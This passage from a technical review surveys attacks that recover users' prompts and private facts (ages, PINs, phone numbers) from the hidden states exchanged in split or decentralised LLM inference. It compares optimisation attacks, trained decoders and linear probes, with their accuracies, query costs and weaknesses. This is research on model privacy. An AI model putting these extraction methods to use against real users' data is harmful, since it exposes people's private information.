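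Fan and colleagues also compared attacks on Qwen3-8B, again after five layers. The average of precision and recall was 99.5% for ActInv, 98.5% for Qu and colleagues' attack and 88.3% for Token Basis Selection. The attacks took between 7 and 10 minutes per prompt. At this depth, plain rounding works so well that checking candidates does not improve on it.

ActInv and SipIt were equally accurate, at about 99.7%, but ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92. To save time, Fan and colleagues had cut each prompt to a tenth of its length for this test. The full prompts averaged 36 tokens, so the shortened ones typically had three or four. They say ActInv's advantage should grow with length, because SipIt reprocesses the recovered prefix for every new token. An eavesdropper can avoid that by storing the prefix's keys and values, as Thomas and colleagues did. The speed advantage is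 therefore uncertain for prompts of ordinary length.

Under the injectivity theorem, no two prompts made of real tokens have the same states. The paper takes this as support for ActInv, on the grounds that vectors which reproduce the observed states perfectly must be the right ones. This doesn't follow, because ActInv searches among arbitrary vectors, and some of those could match the states without being close to the true embeddings. ActInv works well because such false matches are rare in the early layers, as experiments show.

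### Which tokens fail

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski examine how the search fails in GPT-2 Small, using the model's last layer and ten-token prompts from web pages. Their attack recovers one token at a time. It adjusts a single vector after the recovered prefix, lists the tokens nearest to the result, and tests them in order until one reproduces the observed state. If none does, it takes the nearest token.

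| Setting | Maximum steps | Maximum candidates | Prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% |

The paper attributes the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates. But the number of steps also doubled, and a separate test with 2,000 steps and still at most 2,000 candidates reached about 84%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore seems to come from the longer search. The rest means that the correct token was often just outside the 2,000-candidate list. At 10,000 candidates, the list covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the method begins to resemble an exhaustive search.

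Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the many failures on common words and commas to the layout of the embedding table. The embeddings of frequent function words lie close together, so even a small error in the optimised vector brings it nearer to the wrong word. The embeddings of names and digits are further from their neighbours. If this is right, the method does worst on the most predictable parts of a prompt, and it may recover a random password more easily than an ordinary sentence.

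The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not conclusive. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 were word pieces that begin with a space, but most words in running text begin with a space in GPT-2's vocabulary, so many of the errors would fall on them anyway. Likewise, "the" and "of" are so common that they would be near the top of any list of failures. Comparing failure rates for each kind of token would settle the question. Qu and colleagues independently report trouble with function words and punctuation, which supports the explanation, although the confusion of "friend" with "boyfriend" shows that content words can fail for the same reason.

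The eavesdropper can tell whether the recovery has worked without knowing the original prompt. After choosing each token, the attack measures how far that token's state is from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the total mismatch stayed around 10^−11. After a wrong token it jumped, and by the end of the prompt it was about ten orders of magnitude higher. An eavesdropper could go back to where the mismatch jumped and test every token in the vocabulary at that position. The difference is this clear only if the eavesdropper has the exact weights and nobody has altered the states.

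### Prompts and replies together

Some split systems keep both the first and last layers on the user's device, so that the server never handles the prompt or the reply as text. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) presents PIDI, an attack that tries to recover both from such systems.

The server receives states from the device's first layers and sends back states for the last layers to finish processing. The model takes each new token of its reply as input, so the states the server receives eventually cover the prompt and all of the reply except its final token, which the device never needs to process.

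PIDI begins with rough guesses of the prompt and the reply. A trained decoder predicts the prompt from the received states. For the reply, the attack builds a substitute for the device's last layers and uses it to decode the states that the server sent back. Both guesses contain errors because the decoder makes mistakes, the substitute differs from the real layers, and the device may choose at random among several likely tokens. A second stage uses the guesses as starting points for inverting the model. Starting near the true text should help the search avoid the distant local minima that trap searches started from random values.

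*Inverting the Hidden* (2026) extends this research to models that take images as well as text, and investigates whether the transmitted states reveal both.

### How far depth protects a prompt

Dong and colleagues say scores are lower in deep layers partly because the states there contain fewer features of the input text. If that were the main reason, every attack should do worse in those layers, but attacks that test real tokens do hardly any worse.

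| Attack | Model | Layer | Prompt length | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Basis Selection | Llama-2-7B | 32 of 32 | up to 63 tokens | 4.0% |
| Optimisation, 2,000 candidates | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 12 | 10 tokens | 73% |
| Optimisation, 10,000 candidates | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 12 | 10 tokens | 96% |
| SipIt | GPT-2 Small | 12 of 12 | 10 tokens | 100% |
| Token testing with a threshold | Llama-3.1-8B | 26 of 32 | up to 50 tokens | 99.7% |
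| Token testing with a threshold | Gemma-2-2B | 26 of 26 | up to 50 tokens | 100% |

The GPT-2 rows give the fairest comparison, because Słowikowski and Majewski ran all three attacks on identical hidden states from the same 100 prompts and changed only the search method. SipIt was also much faster, taking 0.65 seconds per token compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for the other two attacks.

The best evidence for larger models is the accuracy of Qu and colleagues' attack at different depths of Llama-65B. The table shows their results with five participants.

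| Layers to invert | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 93.2% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Named entities recovered | 77.3% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 65.5% |

When the number of layers quadrupled, the attacker's token accuracy fell by only six percentage points. Recovery of named entities fell more, by 12 points, because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong.

An attack takes more computation when the model is split at a deeper layer. Each layer adds roughly the same amount to every pass, so attacking a split after 30 layers takes about six times as much computation per pass as attacking one after five. But in split inference, the user's device also has to run those layers, and the reason for splitting the model is to spare the device that work.

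Dong and colleagues suspect that the attacker benefits because every layer of a transformer passes on a vector of the same length. Conventional classifiers usually become narrower with depth, which forces them to discard detail.

Fan and colleagues offer another explanation. They estimated how much a small error in a component's output would grow when an attacker works back to its input. Activation functions had low values, so they concluded that these functions are easy to invert. This conclusion is doubtful because their formula also gives low values to functions that are almost flat, where different inputs produce nearly the same output and the input is harder to recover. They also removed components one at a time, expecting the attack to improve most when they removed those with high values, but the correlation between a component's value and the improvement was negative in all four models,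 between −0.59 and −0.81.

Depth seems to matter more when something has disturbed the states. When Fan and colleagues set half the values in each state of Qwen3-0.6B to zero, ActInv's recall on general questions fell from 98.9% with the cut at layer 2 to 69.8% with the cut at layer 7. Without the zeroing, recall was 98.5% at layer 5.

Using an inexact copy of the model also makes recovery less accurate. Dong and colleagues attacked the middle layer of a medical model derived from Llama 3, using the weights of Llama 3 itself. Token Basis Selection reached an F1 of only 32.1% on the counselling messages, compared with 90.6% using the medical model's own weights. Training the copy to imitate the medical model's states raised the score to 43.4%. Qu and colleagues report much higher accuracy for customised models, which may be due to smaller changes in the weights or to their method of checking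 tokens against the states.

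## Recovery by trained decoders when the weights are unknown

Testing candidate tokens and optimising a guessed input both require the model's weights, or a close copy. An eavesdropper without the weights can often send known text through the system, collect the resulting states, and train a decoder network to turn other people's states back into text.

### Decoding each state by itself

Earlier decoders wrote out a whole sentence from the vectors they received. Luo and colleagues found that a much simpler design works. They compared the states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with those for the same sentence about a cat, after the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, a small Meta model. The first three states must be identical, because they can't depend on a later word. The fourth states, for "dog" and "cat", were far apart. The states for "sitting on the floor" differed only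 slightly, although each of them depends on which animal came before. The group summarised this as

h(i) = g(x(i)) + a small shift that depends on the earlier tokens,

where h(i) is the state at position i and x(i) is the token there. A likely reason is that each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so much of the token's own embedding survives.

Results from one pair of sentences after one layer are weak evidence about deep layers, so the group also plotted the states for "the", "and", "one" and "which" in Wikipedia text, after layers 6 and 16 of Llama-3.2. Each word's states formed their own cluster, whatever text came before the word.

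Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*. They matched each state of Llama-2-7B to the most similar entry in the model's embedding table, without any training. Token F1 was 85% at the earliest layer, 62% at layer 15 and 26% at layer 30, so the token's embedding is still easy to identify halfway through the model but much harder near the end.

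If each token has its own cluster, recovering a prompt is a classification problem. Luo and colleagues' decoder is a six-layer feed-forward network that takes one state and scores every token in the vocabulary. To recover the age in the Maria Lopez prompt, it would process only the tenth of the twenty states. Prompt length doesn't matter, and a mistake at one position has no effect on the next.

### Training on text like the target's

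Recovery is easiest when the eavesdropper has sample text from the same source as the prompts. Luo and colleagues tested this case with Wikipedia articles, reading-comprehension questions, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, splitting each collection into training and test parts. Token accuracy was above 90% at every layer they tested in Phi-3.5 (a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters), Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and BERT. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, it was 99.7% after the first layer and 94.1% after the last. About 200 examples of each token were enough for training.

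BERT was the easiest model to decode, even though every position in it attends to every other, which prevents an eavesdropper from recovering tokens one after another by extending a known prefix. Luo and colleagues suggest that training BERT to fill in masked words keeps the clusters further apart.

A decoder with 90% token accuracy would recover only 12% of 20-token prompts perfectly if its errors were independent. One test question was about a "Soviet double agent who was the correspondent for The Times in Spain". From the last layer of Llama-3.2, the decoder returned "double editor" and "journalist", and from GPT-2 it returned "ambassador" instead of "correspondent". The rest of the sentence was almost entirely right.

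### Training on text from elsewhere

Accuracy falls when the training text comes from a different source. A decoder for layer 32 of GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia, recovered 98% of tokens in Wikipedia text but only 61% in the reading-comprehension questions. About a quarter of the questions' tokens never occurred in the training text, so the decoder couldn't have learned to recognise them. But these missing tokens can explain at most about 25 of the 37 lost percentage points, so tokens that did occur in the training text must also have been harder to recognise in the questions.

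Luo and colleagues make up training examples for the missing tokens. For each one, the eavesdropper takes a random stretch of known tokens, cuts it at a random position, adds the missing token at the end and sends the result through the system, repeating this 256 times. The sequences are mostly nonsense, but this matters little if the final token largely determines its own state. Because the length and the preceding tokens vary, the decoder learns how far each cluster spreads.

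The extra examples typically raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The group also trained a decoder this way on Wikipedia and tested it on *PrivatePrompts*, a collection of prompts with invented names, dates and other personal details.

| Model | After the first layer | About halfway | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
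| GPT-2 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% |
| BERT | 98.3% | 95.8% | 86.0% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy above 90% for both matching and mismatched training text. Half of the figures in this table are below 90%, including all four for the last layer.

The decoders recover unusual names least accurately in the printed examples, perhaps because a rare name takes several tokens and every one has to be right. The decoder for the last layer of Phi-3.5 turned "Philip Hardwick, William Adams Nicholson" into "Philip Hardmann, Robert Adams Nicholison". In another prompt, the decoder for Llama-3.2 replaced the operating system Vista with "Mercedes".

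Using made-up examples also requires many more queries. For Phi-3.5, the eavesdropper had to submit about 73 million tokens, compared with 2.4 million when it had matching text. Luo and colleagues estimate that these would cost $91 and $3, respectively, at the prices Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024. Neither amount would deter a serious attacker, and queries on volunteer networks are free.

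### Recovery with very few queries

The hardest case in the study is an eavesdropper with no sample text and a small query allowance. It sends every token in the vocabulary at least once, in random order. For Phi-3.5, that takes as few as 32,064 tokens and would cost about four cents. One labelled state per token is too little to train a good classifier, so the attack collects more labels from the victims' own states:

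1. It finds the labelled states nearest to each observed state. If one token is clearly nearer than the others, the attack accepts it and adds the observed state to the labelled examples.
2. It trains a classifier on the enlarged set, accepts only the predictions with high confidence, adds those too, and repeats.
3. It fills the remaining gaps with a language model such as GPT-2, which chooses among the five nearest tokens for each gap according to how well they fit the preceding text.

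To decide whether one token is clearly nearer than the others, the attack converts the distances to the k nearest tokens into probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, with higher values for nearer tokens, and computes the entropy −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, so the attack accepts a token only if the entropy is below 0.05.

The table gives token accuracy on Wikipedia text, with one or 16 query tokens for each entry in the vocabulary.

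| Model | Query tokens per entry | After the first layer | About halfway | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1 | 92.1% | 40.4% | 13.9% |
| Phi-3.5 | 16 | 100.0% | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 87.5% | 51.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 16 | 95.0% | 70.1% | 33.4% |

Luo and colleagues describe this attack's accuracy as typically above 50%. That is fair for early layers and for many results from middle layers, but wrong for the last layer, where accuracy for these two models was between 13% and 48% across all three text collections.

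The classifier step matters most in deep layers, where the clusters overlap. In GPT-2 with eight query tokens per entry, the nearest-token search alone recovered 25% of Wikipedia tokens after layer 28. The classifier raised this to 52%, and the language model raised it to 59%. After the last layer, all the steps together recovered only 20%.

The group tested models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. They expect the attacks to work on much larger ones because they saw similar clusters in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, but they did not run the attacks on it.

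### Finding a public relative of the model

Most organisations adapt a public model rather than train a large one from scratch, so an eavesdropper who can identify the original may be able to use its weights in place of the unknown ones. Dong and colleagues identify the original with autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. The eavesdropper trains one autoencoder on the states of each candidate public model. An autoencoder trained on Llama 3 should rebuild the states of Llama 3's descendants accurately and those of unrelated models badly. The eavesdropper therefore feeds the unknown states to every autoencoder and picks the model with the smallest error, or none if all the errors are above a set limit.

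They tested the idea on about 200 descendants of Llama 3 and 13 models they counted as independent. The errors for the two groups mostly fell in separate ranges. A combined test with the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families was also almost perfect. Part of that test is easy because a state from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 3,584 numbers and one from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096. Llama 2 and Llama 3 have states of the same length, so telling them apart is better evidence for the method.

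Knowing the target model's ancestor helped less than one might expect. Besides the medical model, Dong and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 using Llama 3 as a surrogate. The table shows the token F1 of their optimisation attack at the middle layer.

| Target | Prompts | Llama 3 unchanged | Llama 3 trained to imitate the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model based on Llama 3 | Counselling messages | 32.1% | 43.4% |
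| Medical model based on Llama 3 | Programming tasks | 18.6% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Counselling messages | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Programming tasks | 15.6% | 16.7% |

Llama 3.1 is an odd target, since a version of it is among the independent models in the identification test. An eavesdropper who trusted that test might not have chosen Llama 3 as the stand-in.

A public model related to the target can be more useful for producing the decoder's training data. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) considers several parties who fine-tune a model together, each holding some of the layers. A curious participant sees the states of the private training text but can't submit text of its own. It runs Wikipedia text through the public model that the fine-tuning started from, trains a decoder on the resulting states, and applies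 the decoder to the private ones. This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers' states very little.

One test used invented personal records as the private text. The decoder recovered 95% to 100% of birthdays exactly, depending on the model, along with 16% to 42% of phone numbers and 42% to 62% of e-mail addresses. (The paper's introduction gives 62% of e-mail addresses for GPT2-XL, but in the detailed results that model's figure is 55%, and 62% is the figure for Bloom-7B1.) The decoder had to share the target's architecture. For Bloom, building the decoder with the type of layer used in another model, Mistral, instead of Bloom's own raised the decoder's perplexity on the personal records from 17 to 7,278. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so this decoder was useless on the records, although it still did well on Wikipedia.

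### Translating states into text

A decoder can also translate the states into text. Wan and colleagues partly did this in 2024 with Embed Parrot, which uses GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to convert deep states back into the target model's input embeddings. The attack then looks up the tokens in the target's embedding table, so it needs that part of the weights. On questions about finance, ROUGE-1 was about 75% for layer 28 of ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English model, and 66% for layer 30 of Llama-2-7B. Lookup without the conversion reached 41% and 26%.

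Embed Parrot was trained on financial text, and its ROUGE-1 for ChatGLM fell to 40% on Wikipedia. Its average for Llama 2 held steady at 66%, but texts of fewer than eight tokens scored 99% and longer ones only about 50%. Wan and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 had memorised some of Wikipedia. A simpler explanation is that the collection contains many blank lines and short headings, which are easy to recover.

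Dong and colleagues decoded text directly from hidden states, which they took from the middle layer of Llama 3.1. They used T5, a Google model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. An extra module first converts each state to the width T5 takes as input. The eavesdropper trains the whole system on its own pairs of text and states and doesn't need the target's weights.

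| Test prompts | Average length in tokens | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training text | 26 | 61.4% | 96.9% |
| General requests written by people | 89 | 13.0% | 65.8% |
| Synthetic prompts | 177 | 0% | 72.9% |

On short, familiar prompts, this is better than the same group's optimisation attacks, which need the weights. Dong and colleagues also report an F1 of 81.6% on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, after training the decoder on general requests.

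The decoder also transferred well between related models. One trained on the states of Llama 3.1 reached an F1 of 78.6% on counselling messages sent to Llama 3, far above any score for the surrogates. A small shift in the states can mislead an optimisation attack, which has to match one embedding among many close neighbours, but a trained decoder seems to tolerate such shifts.

The same transferred decoder does poorly on unfamiliar text. It reached only 40.6% on programming tasks, and more training did not help with code. One prompt containing a database table came back as a string of placeholders for unknown symbols. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the training data, though T5's vocabulary may also contribute because it lacks some symbols that are common in code.

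Errors can also spread, because each token T5 generates depends partly on the tokens it has already generated. Luo and colleagues trained three such decoders on the same data, identical except for their random starting weights. They gave each the first three tokens of an image prompt that continued "photo real organic line 3d glowing". One decoder continued with "picture Octane: The 3d Story" and another with "book is real at the University". The prompt had nothing to do with books or universities, but a university is a natural continuation after "book".

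### Fluent guesses

A decoder trained on text learns which texts are common as well as how states correspond to tokens. Dong and colleagues describe the aim as finding the text x that maximises

p(h | x) × p(x),

where p(h | x) measures how well the text accounts for the observed states h, and p(x) is how likely the text was to begin with. Suppose Maria Lopez's states favour "47" over "41" by two to one, but "41" is three times as common after "I am" in the training data. The combined odds are then three to two in favour of "41", and the decoder returns the wrong age in a perfectly good sentence.

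Guessing can account for much of a decoder's token accuracy. Luo and colleagues applied Phi-3.5's own output matrix, which normally predicts the next token, to its last-layer states for Wikipedia text. The top prediction matched the prompt's actual next token 44% of the time. The state at each position is computed without the token after it, so all of these correct predictions were guesses. The same group considers any token accuracy above 40% enough for a plausible reconstruction. By that standard, an eavesdropper could seem to have recovered a Wikipedia passage by guessing each token from the ones before it.

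Fluent output makes such guesses hard to spot. One prompt in Luo and colleagues' tests asked which day of the week 07 November 1960 was. Their classifier, working from the last layer of Llama-3.2, returned the date with two stray letters attached ("1960gy"). They also adapted Vec2Text, an older method for recovering text from sentence embeddings, to the same layer. It produced a fluent question about the calendar but with the wrong date, January 1, 2020.

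Dong and colleagues' T5 decoder also sometimes drops whole sentences from the middle or end of a prompt. These omissions are hard to spot because the remaining text reads smoothly, whereas their optimisation attack tends to leave foreign words and odd symbols where it fails. A classifier avoids omissions because it returns one token for every state.

Some decoders answer questions about the states instead of reconstructing the text. Interpretability researchers built them to study what a model represents internally. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives a question along with another model's states, which take the place of some words in its prompt. An eavesdropper could use a similar tool to ask where a user lives.

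A trained decoder's answer might come from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested a decoder on questions such as which currency a country uses. It answered 64% correctly on average when given Llama 3's hidden states, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama 3 given the original text instead. The decoder therefore only had to recover the country's name from the states and could supply the currency itself.

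To check that the states contained the text, Li and colleagues trained another decoder on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct it. Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructions, and again averaged 64%. The information that leaks is therefore the input. When the question-answering decoder had knowledge that the target model lacked, it made up answers from that knowledge. If asked for Maria Lopez's nationality, such a decoder might infer one from her name and present it as a fact from her prompt.

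*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that these answers are plain text with no indication of certainty. It cites an earlier finding that one such tool "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

Recovering random values is the best evidence that a decoder isn't just guessing. The phone numbers in Dai and colleagues' test were randomly generated, so a decoder trained on Wikipedia could hardly have guessed the 42% that it recovered. Recovery was higher for jobs, at 89% to 98%, but this is weaker evidence because common occupations are easier to guess.

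An eavesdropper who can still query the model can check a reconstructed prompt by submitting it and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. They could also run the exact token-by-token attack by using queries instead of the weights.

This might take fewer tokens than training a decoder. Thomas and colleagues needed about 100 candidates per token when a language model ranked them. At that rate, a 50-token prompt would take 5,000 queries averaging about 25 tokens, or roughly 130,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues' attack needs 73 million tokens for training on mismatched text, which would be enough for more than 500 such prompts. They did not test this approach, and sending thousands of nearly identical queries would be easier to notice than storing states. But if anyone can submit text and see the states it produces, keeping the weights secret offers little protection.

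## Reading single facts: numbers, ages and names

An eavesdropper who only wants Maria Lopez's age can use a probe trained to read that one property, without reconstructing her whole prompt. Training the probe requires some states with known answers, but not the model's weights. But the eavesdropper has to choose the question in advance. A probe trained to read ages returns an age for any state, even one from a prompt about football.

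The difficulty depends on where the fact is in relation to the observed state:

- The prompt contains "47", and the eavesdropper has the state at that position.
- The prompt contains "47", but the eavesdropper has only a later state, such as the one at the final full stop. Attention must have carried the age there.
- The prompt never gives an age, but the writer mentions grown-up children or an approaching pension.

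When the eavesdropper has the number's own hidden state, token testing and trained decoders recover the number well, so a probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute. Probes matter more when a system stores only one state for the whole prompt, or when the prompt doesn't state the fact and the eavesdropper would have to infer it even from a perfect reconstruction.

### How a linear probe works

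The simplest probe for a number computes a weighted sum of the entries in the state:

guess = w·h + b.

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one for each entry, and b is a constant. The eavesdropper collects n states h(1), …, h(n) with known answers y(1), …, y(n), then chooses w and b to minimise

Σⱼ (w·h(j) + b − y(j))² + λ‖w‖².

The first part is the total squared error. The second part, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. For a yes-or-no question, the probe converts the sum into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). For a digit, it can compute ten such scores and pick the digit with the highest one.

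The penalty matters because a state has thousands of entries and the eavesdropper may have only a hundred examples. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what goes wrong without it. If the coordinates are rotated so that they don't correlate with one another, the weight for each direction is

(covariance with the answer) / (variance + λ/n).

A direction unrelated to age will still have some covariance with age by chance. Suppose there are 100 examples, the answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the unrelated direction has a standard deviation of 0.01. The chance covariance is typically 0.01/√100 = 0.001. Least squares divides this by the direction's variance, 0.0001, and gives the direction a weight of 10. With λ = 1, the divisor becomes 0.0101 and the weight falls to about 0.1.

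Emneby and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on Llama-2-7B, using the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Least squares left 7% of the variance in birth years unexplained, and their preferred ridge probe left 25%. This comparison favors least squares, because the group measured the errors on the same people they used to fit the probes. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 people, least squares would explain about half the variance even if the states were random noise.

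The group mainly asked whether the model itself uses the information a probe reads. They took the value along a probe's direction from the model's hidden state for one person and put it into the state for another. Doing this with the least-squares direction barely changed the model's prediction of the birth decade, but with the ridge direction the prediction moved towards the first person's decade and the error roughly halved. An eavesdropper only needs the probe to work on new people, whether or not the model uses the information.

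### How models represent numbers

Research on birth years suggests that models represent some quantities roughly as positions on a line. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They used the state at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers, to predict the year the model would give. Seven weighted sums of the state's 5,120 entries were enough to explain 91% of the variance. Pushing the state further along one such direction made the model give later and later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper, born in 1902.

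Explaining 91% of the variance in birth years still leaves a typical error of √0.09, or 0.3, times their standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 50 years, the typical error would be 15 years.

Also, the model had learned the birth year in training rather than from the prompt, and an eavesdropper who recovered the name could look the year up. The model probably doesn't know the birth year of a private person like Maria Lopez, so these experiments are better evidence of how models represent quantities than of whether hidden states reveal private ages.

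When a number appears in the text, its individual digits are easier to read than its overall value. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000, one at a time. They trained probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200. A probe for the whole value was exactly right less than 1% of the time. Separate probes for each digit got every digit right 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all layers from the third onwards.

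The digit probes place the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Digit t corresponds to the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

The probe turns the state into two coordinates, and their angle on a circle gives the digit. Since 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, a small error could turn 50 into 59, or 5820 into 5829. An equally small error in the first digit would turn 5820 into 4820 or 6820. Llama 3 makes similar mistakes in its own arithmetic. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100.

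The test was fairly easy because the model received only the number, with no text around it, and almost every four-digit number in the range began with 1. But Llama splits "1847" into "184" and "7", and the probe read only the state at the last token, so attention had to move information about the first three digits to that position. Levy and Geva left out the earliest layers for this reason.

The wrong type of probe can miss a number that the model encodes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes did poorly at reading a model's answers to three-digit arithmetic questions, while other probes were highly accurate in the deeper layers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) designed a probe around wave-like patterns in number embeddings and decoded the values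 almost perfectly.

That result alone gives an eavesdropper nothing new, since they can already identify a token by looking up its embedding in the model's table. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the same probe could read numbers at different layers of a model. This is more useful to an eavesdropper, who might train a probe on states from one layer and use it on states from another.

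Other probes estimate only the approximate size of a number. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict log₂ of a number from the hidden state at its last token. An error of 0.1 on this scale is about 7%, so the estimate for a true value of 5,820 could be anywhere from 5,430 to 6,240. An estimate that close would be a serious leak if the number were someone's monthly salary, but it would be almost useless for guessing a PIN.

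### A PIN read from a later state

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the digits of a number are still readable once the model is working on a different task. They put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's instructions, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for a list of random even numbers. The probes read the PIN from the hidden state at the first token of the reply.

The group trained a separate probe for each digit position on 90 PINs. On the 30 test PINs, the best probe for the first digit was right 97.8% of the time. The best accuracies for the four positions averaged about 80%, far above chance and both controls. In Phi-3.5-Mini, a probe at layer 19 predicted the first digit correctly every time.

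If the first digit is at 97.8% and the average is 80%, the other three must average about 74%. Assuming independent errors and equal accuracy for those three, the chance of getting a whole PIN right is

0.978 × 0.74³ ≈ 0.40.

That would be about 12 of the 30 test PINs, while a random guess has a 0.01% chance of being right. If we don't assume independence, the same averages are consistent with anything from 20% to 74%. The figure for new PINs is probably lower, because these are the best scores on the test PINs.

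The sample is also small. For each digit in each position, the probe had about nine training examples and three test examples. A probe that never recognised a 7 in the third position would therefore get only about three more test PINs wrong. So the experiment is strong evidence that the digits reach later states, but it gives only a rough idea of how often an eavesdropper could read them all.

The PIN also appeared in the same sentence every time. That is realistic for an application that inserts a password into fixed instructions, but less so for someone who mentions a PIN halfway through a long conversation. The first digit was the easiest, possibly because the model was about to write a number itself, and a first digit was more useful for that than the others.

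Bhardwaj and colleagues used the probes only to study how the leak works. Their attack used the model's written replies. For each PIN, they collected about 20 lists of random numbers and checked which candidate PIN made those lists most likely. This recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly and put 36 of the 50 among the top five guesses, but the attacker needed to know the model's weights and the wording of the prompt.

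An eavesdropper who had a hidden state and knew the rest of the prompt could recover a PIN without a probe or training examples. They could insert every PIN from 0000 to 9999 into the prompt, run the model on each version, and keep the PIN whose state matched. This takes 10,000 runs for a PIN and about 100 for an age. It should work whenever rounding or noise is small compared with the gaps between the candidates' states.

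This method requires the eavesdropper to know the rest of the text. If Maria Lopez wrote the message in her own words, even one word the eavesdropper didn't know would alter the later states, and the right PIN might no longer give the closest match. A trained probe can work despite some variation in wording if its training examples varied in similar ways.

### Facts kept in a recurrent state

Fu and colleagues looked at a harder version of reading from a later state. The hybrid models they studied replace some of their attention layers with recurrent layers. An attention layer keeps separate entries for each token, while a recurrent layer keeps one table of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. In one common design, the update is

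S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ,

where S is the old table, S′ is the new one, I is the identity matrix, and k and v are the token's key and value. The number α sets how much of the old table survives, and β sets how strongly the new token overwrites what is there. Every entry ends up as a mixture of contributions from many tokens, so there is no position for "47" that an eavesdropper could look up.

The first experiment used Granite-4.0-H-350M, a small hybrid model, and 128 invented people. Each person's history included one of four values for a private "condition" and one of four rules for how the model should respond. The group trained a linear classifier on 96 people and tested it on the other 32, whose histories used different wording.

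The observer saw only how many of the eight bits were ones in each of 8,192 randomly chosen numbers, or 0.149% of the about 5.5 million in the state. The classifier still identified the condition 68.8% of the time in one run and 82.8% in the other, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It identified the response rule every time in both runs.

The two runs used newly generated histories and different samples of the state, and with only 32 test people a gap of 14 points isn't surprising. Counting each person once, a 95% interval around 68.8% would run from about 51% to 82%. When the group used the training data to choose which numbers to observe, 32 numbers, or about six in every million, gave 75% accuracy in both runs.

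A larger experiment with Qwen3.5-2B tested two private facts on 128 new people per run. The observer again saw 8,192 numbers.

| Fact | Run 1 | Run 2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Private word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Both correct | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |

Multiplying the two separate accuracies gives 35.9% and 29.9%, very close to the measured figures for both facts together. The errors were therefore nearly independent, as the estimate for whole PINs assumes. But each of these facts had only four possible values, or two bits of information, while a four-digit PIN has about 13 bits. High accuracy on the condition therefore doesn't mean an observer could read a PIN from the same state.

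After 24 turns on public topics, the classifier still identified the condition 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for matched histories in which the group had replaced the condition. The group had trained the classifier before those turns and didn't update it, so some of the decline may have occurred because the state came to represent the condition differently. A classifier trained on later states might do better.

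The information also influenced what the model did next. The group copied the recurrent state from one history into another that differed only in its response rule, without changing the attention layers' stored entries. In all 384 pairs of histories, this shifted the model's next decision towards the rule in the copied state.

### Ages inferred from writing

Fu and colleagues also tried to infer ages without giving the model age labels. They gave Qwen3.5-2B only the text of 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors, from the SynthPAI dataset. A probe used 0.174% of the recurrent state to estimate the age of authors who weren't in its training data.

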